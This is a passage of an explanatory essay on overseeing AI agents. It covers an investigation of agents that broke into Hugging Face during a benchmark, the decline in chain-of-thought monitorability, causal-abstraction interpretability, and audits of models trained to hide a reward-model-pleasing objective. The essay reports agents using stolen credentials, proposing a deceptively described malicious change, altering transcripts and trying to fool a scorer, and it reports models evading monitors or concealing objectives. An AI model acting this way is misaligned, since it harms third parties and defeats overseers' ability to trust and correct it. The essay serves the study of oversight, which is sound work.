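So the investigators had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. In each of 12 sweeps, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries, a sample of the rest and some of the surrounding text, and wrote a report. The investigators read parts of these reports and checked selected passages themselves.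 Like Anthropic's system, this method depends on the model noticing, on the first pass, whatever will turn out to matter.

The investigators also tested whether the record was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an agent search the transcripts for the author of each. The agent found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. The investigators concluded from this that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

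This test had helped earlier. For the first two visits, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced messages about the attack, they found that most of the senders were missing from this set. A larger check by OpenAI put its coverage at roughly 30%, which shows that an overseer who reads every available transcript may still see only a minority of what happened. OpenAI then provided the fuller set, which the investigators say substantially changed and expanded their report.

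The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious alterations, but they couldn't rule out that they had missed others.

### Why attack for answers they already had?

An early press account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, reported that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions instead of solving the tasks. This is a natural reading of the actions alone, since the agents were taking a test and broke into a place that might hold the answers.

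But by then the agents did not need to attack anybody to get a flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into the program.

METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. From what they had read about the benchmark, the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the named vulnerability. Many of them had impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into as intended. An agent with such a task could produce the right flag, but not through the named vulnerability, so it looked for a way to make the scorer accept the flag anyway. Some agents hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would contain clues.

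The agents were wrong about the scorer, because nothing in OpenAI's setup checked how an agent had got its flag. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had generated. The mistake was understandable, since the task instructions also said that agents would fail if they used another approach.

"Belief" here means only what an agent wrote in its reasoning and took for granted in its actions. One can explain the attack this way without deciding whether a language model believes things as people do. But the explanation doesn't work without some such notion:

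| What the agent is after | What it believes about scoring | What one would expect it to do |
|---|---|---|
| A passing score | The right flag is enough | Submit the flag and stop |
| A passing score | The scorer also checks how it got the flag | Try to find out how the scorer works, or how to fool it |
| Access to Hugging Face for its own sake | Either | Attack, whether or not it has the flag |

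The top two rows have the same aim and differ only in the belief. Suppose an investigator knew every action the agents took and the real scoring rule, but not what the agents thought the rule was. The attack would look useless as a way to pass, and the investigator might well conclude, as in the bottom row, that the agents wanted access to other people's systems for its own sake. Knowing the real rule would make the investigator's explanation worse, because the agents were acting on a different one.

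The evidence for the belief is fairly strong because it comes from the agents' actions as well as their reasoning. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the generated flag for their own task, since they thought merely having it in the transcript could disqualify them. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to learn something about the scorer for the others. These actions make little sense if the agents thought the flag was enough to pass.

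METR's evidence about individual motives is weaker. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and tagged the reasons it found for joining, allowing several per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
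| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent had to choose one main motive for each of the 100 agents, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of another run might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it. If 16 of the agents given the first label should have had the second, the second motive would be more common.

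Theft therefore remains a possible explanation. An agent that already had the flag could still want somebody else's worked solution, perhaps to make its own success look legitimate. The fact that the agents had the flag rules out only the simplest kind of theft, in which they were after an answer they didn't have.

The 700 agents may also not have shared a single motive. Many joined after the attack had started and had no clear idea how it would help them. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but "task impossible, peers doing it". Some thought that the programs they were supposed to attack might be running on Hugging Face's servers, and the investigators couldn't determine whether the agents had any good reason to think so. The high-level description "the agents wanted to understand the scorer" fits most of these histories, but it leaves out the differences between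 an agent that planned the work and one that followed the others.

An experiment could test this explanation using agents who know that the scorer checks only the flag. If agents attack because they think the scorer reads their transcripts, these agents should submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone. If they attack anyway, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. METR couldn't run this experiment on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR had argued before the investigation that outside investigators should be able to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

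The agents' later behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs, so nobody knows what they would have done with information about the scorer if they had found it.

### Analysts that needed checking

The investigators say they had to defer substantially to their AI analysts, even though the analysts were often unreliable. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

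A subtler problem was that the analysis model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

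This bias matters particularly for motives, because an analyst that accepts an agent's account of itself will report the motive the agent states, and the table of motives consists entirely of such reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, so it was partly judging its own conduct. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but aren't confident they would have noticed.

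Findings that something was rare need more caution than findings that it happened. A person can confirm an example by reading the passage, but a claim that examples are rare holds only if the analysts didn't miss many. The sweeps found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was going on, and none that did so. They also found little reasoning about how to avoid being noticed by people, as opposed to automated checks. But one early sweep for deception missed a kind of behaviour that a later, more specific sweep found in many transcripts.

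Other limits came from the terms of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July and left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators say they note any removals that were important to their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so outsiders mostly have to trust their reading of the transcripts. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR stands by its claims, but acknowledges that when it negotiated the wording it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators again.

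Despite these reservations, the work was worth doing this way. The investigators think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes, but no person could have read the material in six days.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Much of what METR learned about beliefs and motives came from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. There were some grounds for trusting them in this case. The agents worried a great deal about what a scorer would find in their recorded actions but seemed not to expect it to read their reasoning. A search found no evidence that agents planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer. OpenAI also tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so that the models have less incentive to make their reasoning look good.

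In December 2025, OpenAI was fairly optimistic that models' chains of thought would remain monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used then didn't seem to reduce monitorability much.

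In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its chain-of-thought monitoring. Until then it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it had considered riskiest, which was internal use of its most advanced models and their reinforcement learning, but the attack had started in an evaluation.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the model's system card (OpenAI's report on its tests and risks), which explains that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI tested this under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, where the model had an incentive to evade the monitor. The Stack reports that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most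 output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that in one test, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, as deeply worried by the trend, because monitoring reasoning is a core part of the company's safety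 strategy and has "no good substitute now".

The reasons for the decline are unclear, and Korbak said that OpenAI was investigating them. One possible cause is a change in how the model works. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design in which part of the reasoning isn't in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information, which first reported on the design, of causing undue alarm.

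If an agent writes that it is trying to get around a scanner and then does so, that is good evidence of its purpose, even when monitorability is low. But as monitorability falls, clean reasoning becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, and its reasoning reveals this in 90% of those runs and never suggests misbehaviour in the others. The chance that a run with clean reasoning is bad is then 0.001/0.991, or about 0.1%. If the reasoning reveals the misbehaviour only half the time, the chance rises to 0.005/0.995, or about 0.5%. That is about five times as high, and the overseer can't see the change in the transcripts.

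An investigation like METR's starts from a known attack and can compare what agents wrote with what they did, but a monitor watching a session in progress often has to decide before there is much to compare. OpenAI's long-running model stated its purpose openly, which made it an easy case for such a monitor. When a model writes less, the monitor has to infer the model's purpose from actions that each look acceptable. An independent record from the operating system could confirm those actions but usually not their purpose.

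An overseer can avoid relying on a model's reasoning by testing whether the model stays within limits fixed in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports such a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may have an incentive to go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a failure that OpenAI already knew about. But the percentages don't show why Astra stayed within its limits, because a model that respects the limits would get the same score as one that has learned to recognise this kind of test. The two could behave very differently in a situation that doesn't resemble the test.

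## A neural network said to carry out a known algorithm

Test scores don't show why a model behaves well, so an overseer may want to know how it arrives at its outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) points out that researchers can measure and change every activation in a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. But an overseer can't tell from a list of activations alone whether the network compared a price with a limit or guessed from the first digit.

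Causal abstraction is the most exact theory of when a high-level description, such as "it compares the price with the limit", is true of a detailed system. Researchers can test its claims by experiment. Atticus Geiger and several groups of coauthors developed much of the version for neural networks.

### Intervening on two levels

A causal model is a set of variables. Each variable has a set of possible values and a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing the other variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses the example of adding three digits x, y and z. One algorithm computes S = x + y, then outputs S + z.

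An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, overriding that variable's mechanism and leaving all other mechanisms unchanged. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and an intervention sets S to 9, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables. An abstraction map connects the network to the algorithm using two functions, τ and ω. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. It computes the value of each of the algorithm's variables from the values of a group of activations. The groups can't overlap, and τ ignores activations outside them. The function ω translates interventions, so that "give these activations these values" becomes "set S to 9".

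Let run(N, i) be the state of the network N after intervention i, and run(A, j) the state of the algorithm A after intervention j. Then A is an abstraction of N if

τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

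Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every map of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and treating several values of a group as one. The equation fails if the map drops something that affects the algorithm's variables, whereas a summary of a log can drop an important detail without anyone noticing.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose somebody claims that a certain group of activations holds S. To test this:

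1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save those activations.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), replacing the same activations with the saved ones.
3. Check the output. If the claim is right, S is now 4 + 5 = 9 while z is still 3, so the network should output 12.

This is an interchange intervention. The tester doesn't need to know how the network encodes the number 9, because the tester copies activations that the network itself produced.

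Checking outputs alone wouldn't test the claim, because a network can add three numbers in several ways. The four tiny networks below each have two internal units, and the claim for each is that the first unit holds S.

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Result for (1, 2, 3) | Result after the swap | Swaps that fit the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | z | Sum of both units | 6 | 12 | 100% |
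| x | y + z | Sum of both units | 6 | 9 | 10% |
| x + y + z | 0 | Sum of both units | 6 | 15 | 10% |
| x + y | x + y + z | Second unit | 6 | 6 | 6.7% |

All four add every set of three digits correctly, so their outputs are identical until somebody intervenes.

In the bottom row, the first unit contains x + y, but the network never uses that unit. A probe like the ones in the diamond experiments would still read the sum perfectly. Geiger, Lu and colleagues make the same criticism of probes, which can find information that plays no part in what a network does.

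A single swap can mislead. If the saved activations come from (4, 2, 6) instead, the networks in the top two rows both output 9. To establish the claim, the tester would have to get the right result for all million pairs of inputs. The last column gives the share of these pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Researchers call this share the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

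IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025), an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% for every variable means that each possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. For large networks, researchers estimate the IIA from a sample of interventions.

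Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not". One network, based on the language model BERT, got 88% of the hardest cases right, and the other got 46%. They found through swaps that the better network partly followed an algorithm that works out the logical relation phrase by phrase, but they found no sign of this in the weaker one.

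### Finding the right activations

Networks rarely keep a quantity in one convenient place. Suppose two neurons hold a = 3S + 4z and b = 4S − 3z, and the network outputs (7a + b)/25, which equals S + z. Swapping in values from (4, 5, 6) during a run on (1, 2, 3) then gives:

| What the tester replaces | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| Neuron a | 51 | 3 | 14.4 |
| Neuron b | 21 | 18 | 6.6 |
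| The combination (3a + 4b)/25, which equals S | 39 | 27 | 12 |

Neither neuron holds S, but a combination of the two does. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such combinations automatically. It treats the activations in a layer as a point in space and rotates the axes until one or more of them line up with the variable:

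1. Choose a layer, decide how many of the new axes S may occupy, and start with an arbitrary rotation.
2. Rotate the activations for two inputs, copy the coordinates for S from one to the other, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer, and repeat with other inputs.

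The network's own parameters stay the same throughout. The rotation leaves some axes for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour in question, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. The researchers then measure the IIA on input pairs they didn't use in the search.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found perfect matches in their two experiments. In one, the variable was supposed to record whether one word entails another, but the researchers could split its activations into parts that identified the individual words. The network may therefore have stored which words it had seen rather than the relation between them, even though the swaps for the relation worked perfectly. In the other experiment, about whether two objects were equal, they couldn't split the variable this way.

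### How Alpaca checked a price

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked Alpaca to say yes if a price lay between two limits and no otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They proposed four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly, and used an extension of DAS that also learns how many axes each variable needs.

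| What the algorithm computes on the way | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | About 60% |
| The two limits as a single range | 72% | About 60% |

The first two algorithms fit much better than the others. They are also compatible, since the first is a coarser description of the same procedure, in which a single step handles everything after the lower limit. So even a very good match needn't be the only correct one. (An IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because some swaps put the model in a better state than it reached by itself.)

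The match also held when the researchers changed the task. They learned a rotation with the limits fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51, and IIA stayed at about 95%. IIA was 83% both when they added irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". Alpaca's own accuracy was 84% in both of these tests.

As a control, the researchers ran the same search on an untrained network with Alpaca's architecture and random parameters, which couldn't do the task. The IIA reached 69% in places, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. They could also find directions in the untrained network's activations that made it say "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But its IIA fell to zero on each robustness check. The control shows an overseer how high a score the search can produce on a network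 that doesn't carry out the algorithm.

Alpaca is small by the standards of 2026, and some later work has used even smaller models. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), for example, examines how GPT-2 small adds three numbers. Studies like these show that the method can find an algorithm for a narrow task in a small model, which is much less than showing that it would work on an agent that runs for days on a company's servers.

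### Average error and worst error

In practice the equation for abstraction almost never holds exactly, so researchers measure how nearly it holds. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction by three choices: a measure of the distance between the network's translated state and the algorithm's state, a probability for each intervention, and a way to combine the distances into one number. IIA scores each swap 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, then takes the average. Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019 to use the largest distance instead of the average, which makes the probabilities irrelevant.

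The two measures can give opposite impressions. Suppose a network adds as the algorithm does, except that it outputs 0 whenever it runs on (7, 7, 7). Only one input in 1,000 triggers the exception, so the IIA is 99.9%. But the worst error is 25, which occurs when the tester swaps in S = 18 and the network outputs 0 instead of 25. An overseer who fears a rare failure, such as an agent deleting files only when it reads a certain phrase, should look at the worst error.

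Sampling doesn't measure the worst error. A test of 1,000 random swaps would miss the exception 37% of the time, or 99.9% of the time if only one input in a million triggered it. In a small enough case, researchers can check every possibility. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand that compares shapes, with three possible shapes in four positions, and verified by computer that the algorithm matches it under every swap. Swapping both intermediate variables allows 531,441 combinations, which is few enough to check, but nobody can list every prompt that a language model might receive.

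The worst-case error is also too strict for choosing between imperfect explanations. With yes-or-no outputs, a single mismatch gives the largest possible error, so all four explanations of Alpaca do equally badly. Two of them have a much lower average error than the others. An overseer could use the average to choose an explanation and then look for exceptions where they would do the most harm. This is the same as giving dangerous inputs a higher probability in the average, and it works only if the overseer can guess what those inputs look like.

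### When the map does the work

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map may rearrange a layer's activations in any reversible way, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

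- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps whose values come from runs on actual inputs, as in the tests above.

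The second and third conditions indicate how such a map can succeed. Since every input leaves a different pattern, the map can work like a lookup table. Given the patterns for (4, 5, 6) and (1, 2, 3), it identifies both inputs, computes that the answer after the swap should be 12, and inserts a pattern that makes the network output 12. The map does the addition itself, so it can succeed however the network adds the numbers. This closely resembles the vault's reporter that finds whatever interpretation makes its answers true.

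Sutter and colleagues consider their conditions reasonable. They prove that an untrained transformer, the usual kind of language model, almost certainly satisfies the second if its numbers have unlimited precision. But the condition excludes some networks for which the claim about S would be most convincing. A layer that holds only x + y and z has the same values for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

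A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. In one experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. With rotations, the IIA of this algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, and a researcher might have concluded that the network had finished with those comparisons by then. That conclusion no longer followed with more flexible, non-linear maps, because IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex map, IIA was over 80% even when the network was untrained.

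The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models read text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and had to complete it with the other person's name. The algorithm uses a single variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

| Pythia models | Can they do the task? | IIA with a non-linear map |
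|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all sizes | No | 100% |
| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | No | Lower than when untrained |
| Trained, 410 million parameters | Yes | Nearly 100% |

The top row is the strongest evidence against the unrestricted method. An untrained model has no algorithm for choosing names, so a perfect score can't be evidence that it uses one. These experiments also go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

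But the search didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in one step, the IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps weren't powerful enough, because the information seemed to be present in the network.

### Simpler maps and new inputs

One response is to allow only simple maps. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score with linear maps (rotations) rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the score with the largest non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear maps' score reflected something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

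Restricting the map is reasonable if networks store their variables in a simple form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite many studies in which linear maps were enough. They know of no case where a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found clear examples in small networks trained to repeat sequences. The absence of known cases in large models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers who look only for linear variables are likely to miss any others.

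Even a rotation can give a misleading match. If a layer only copies x, y and z, and the network does all the adding later, a rotation can still make one axis measure x + y and another x − y. Copying x + y from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), while leaving x − y at −1, changes the layer to (4, 5, 3). The later layers then output 12, as the claim about S requires. The same happens for every other pair of inputs, so the layer passes with an IIA of 100% although the network has not added anything yet.

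A tester can catch this by testing rival claims on the same layer. The copying layer would also pass a test for x alone, but a layer that held only x + y and z would fail it. The study of GPT-2 small takes this approach, comparing the hypothesis that a layer still holds all three numbers separately with the hypotheses that it has added one of the three possible pairs, or all three. This approach only helps if the tester thinks of the right rival claims.

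The other main response is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. In the Pythia experiments, the maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low when the names hadn't appeared in the search. One would expect this from something like a lookup table, and it fits the earlier finding that the match for the untrained network with Alpaca's architecture disappeared on the robustness checks.

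Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map between them is very complicated, because the map would in principle let somebody control the network by setting the algorithm's variables. But they don't think this explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should help to predict what the network will do in untested cases, and an arbitrary map won't. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps did help to predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price lies between two limits might be given the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. If the variable for "above the lower limit" still takes the right value, the model is likely to answer correctly.

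This response seems better for an overseer, who usually wants to know what a model will do next and can test a prediction without first settling how networks store information. But somebody has to choose the new inputs, and a map that transfers from dollars to lira might still fail on the unusual input that most worries the overseer.

### What an algorithm leaves out about a goal

Suppose researchers examine the model behind the backup agent and find a variable for "the checksums match". When they swap in the value "no match" from another run, the agent stops deleting the originals, and the swap has the same effect with new files and servers. They would have good evidence that the agent's decision to delete depends on this variable. The transcript can't provide such evidence, because an agent can write that it compared the checksums and then ignore the result.

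But the swap tests how the model uses the variable, not whether the variable is correct. If a faulty program logs a match for a truncated copy, the variable will probably take the wrong value and the agent will delete the originals, as the algorithm predicts. For Geiger, Harding and Icard, something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong in this way. The overseer still has to check the files to find out whether the copy is complete.

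Knowing the algorithm also doesn't tell researchers what the agent is aiming at. One agent might compare checksums whenever it is about to delete something, while another might do so only when its instructions mention that somebody will read the log. If the instructions mention this in every test run, the same algorithm fits both agents perfectly. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to add the variable "somebody will read the log" to their hypothesis and vary it across runs. If they don't think of that variable, a high score on the simpler hypothesis gives them no reason to look for it.

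An unsuccessful search doesn't show that the variable is absent either. Wu and colleagues explain in the Alpaca study that the network may store a variable in a form their method can't find, and that researchers can test only the algorithms they think of. It is fairly easy to list the plausible algorithms for a price check, but much harder to list the aims a model might have picked up in training. This makes it difficult to search a model for an aim that nobody has described.

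## A language model trained to pursue a hidden objective

Auditors usually can't check their conclusions about a model's aims, because there is no record of the aims that training produced. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by deliberately giving a model an objective and training it not to reveal it. They then asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

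The objective was to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during RLHF. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, audited the same model later and describe its training, which had two stages:

1. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, read invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, and others are harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor.
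2. Further training rewarded the model for acting on 47 of these preferences and for concealing that it was doing so.

The builders used the five remaining preferences to check what the model had learned. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, there would be no reason to expect it to act on the other five, but it did, even though training had never rewarded them. "It does what it thinks reward models like" therefore describes the model better than a list of habits does.

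Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. When they trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, it also acted more often on the held-out preferences. Training it only to copy high-scoring answers generalised less well.

Even so, the test leaves some doubt about the model's objective. The model might act on the held-out preferences because it has learned to behave like the AI systems in the documents, whether or not it expects a reward. To distinguish this imitation from reward-seeking, a tester can describe a new preference that appears in no document and see whether the model acts on it.

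### Questioning the model and searching its data

One of the invented preferences is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, so keeping quiet about this is part of the objective. After its final training, the Llama model almost never admitted to having the objective, even when the questioner already knew about it.

Auditors can try to get around this by making the model write something other than the assistant's replies. They can have it write the user's next message, or complete a sentence that describes the assistant's odd behaviour and then mentions its root cause. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the first method revealed something about the reward-model preferences in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and the second in 11.4%. Even low rates like these can be enough, because an auditor can easily draw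 many samples. At a rate of 1.2%, 100 samples give a 70% chance of at least one revealing answer. But both methods failed on the Llama model, so an auditor can't rely on them.

Searching the training data works well if the auditor looks in the right place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the audit to AI agents, and those with only the first-stage data did better than those with all of it. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected the problem to come from there. Agents with only the first-stage data searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the fictional paper almost immediately.

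### From an active feature to an objective

Auditors can also look inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features. If h is the list of activations at one word, a common version computes

f = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Df + c,

where f lists the strength of each feature and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ. The second term penalises active features, so only a few out of many thousands are active at any word. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the text where it is most active. An auditor doesn't need to propose an algorithm first, as one does for interchange interventions, and can simply read which labels come up.

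Because a human team can't play the same auditing game twice, Anthropic built agents that can play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one agent that used interpretability tools to look inside the model and hypothesized that it recommends bottled water too often. The agent confirmed this by asking for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water.

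This confirms a habit but not an objective. Bottled water could come from overcautious health advice, for example. That explanation becomes less likely once the agent also finds chocolate in recipes that don't need it, and the agent can then find a common cause in the training data. In one audit report that Anthropic published, an agent traced the model's odd behaviours to fictional studies in the training data and counted more than 630 references to them. The builders' test with the held-out preferences independently supports the same conclusion, because it predicts behaviour that neither the agent nor the training had singled out.

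A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. Investigators of real incidents can make the same mistake by settling on a motive too soon. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

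The evidence from features has a further problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that earlier agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents.

The evidence from Llama is more encouraging, though incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They found one feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when it processed text about the Oxford paper. But they knew which habits to look for, and in the original Llama this feature responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry, so an auditor reading its label might well ignore it. The researchers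 didn't run an auditing game and aren't sure the feature would have helped an auditing team.

### AuditBench

One hidden objective is a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

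An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run, and it made ten guesses at the end of each one. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in large batches | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the user's role, in large batches | 53.2% |
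| Replies whose opening words the tool had fixed, in large batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent reads all the results. These were the best tools overall, and none of them uses the internals of the model being studied.

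The agents' success depended about as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on which tool the agents used. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but in 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these harder models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it on models with the stronger training.

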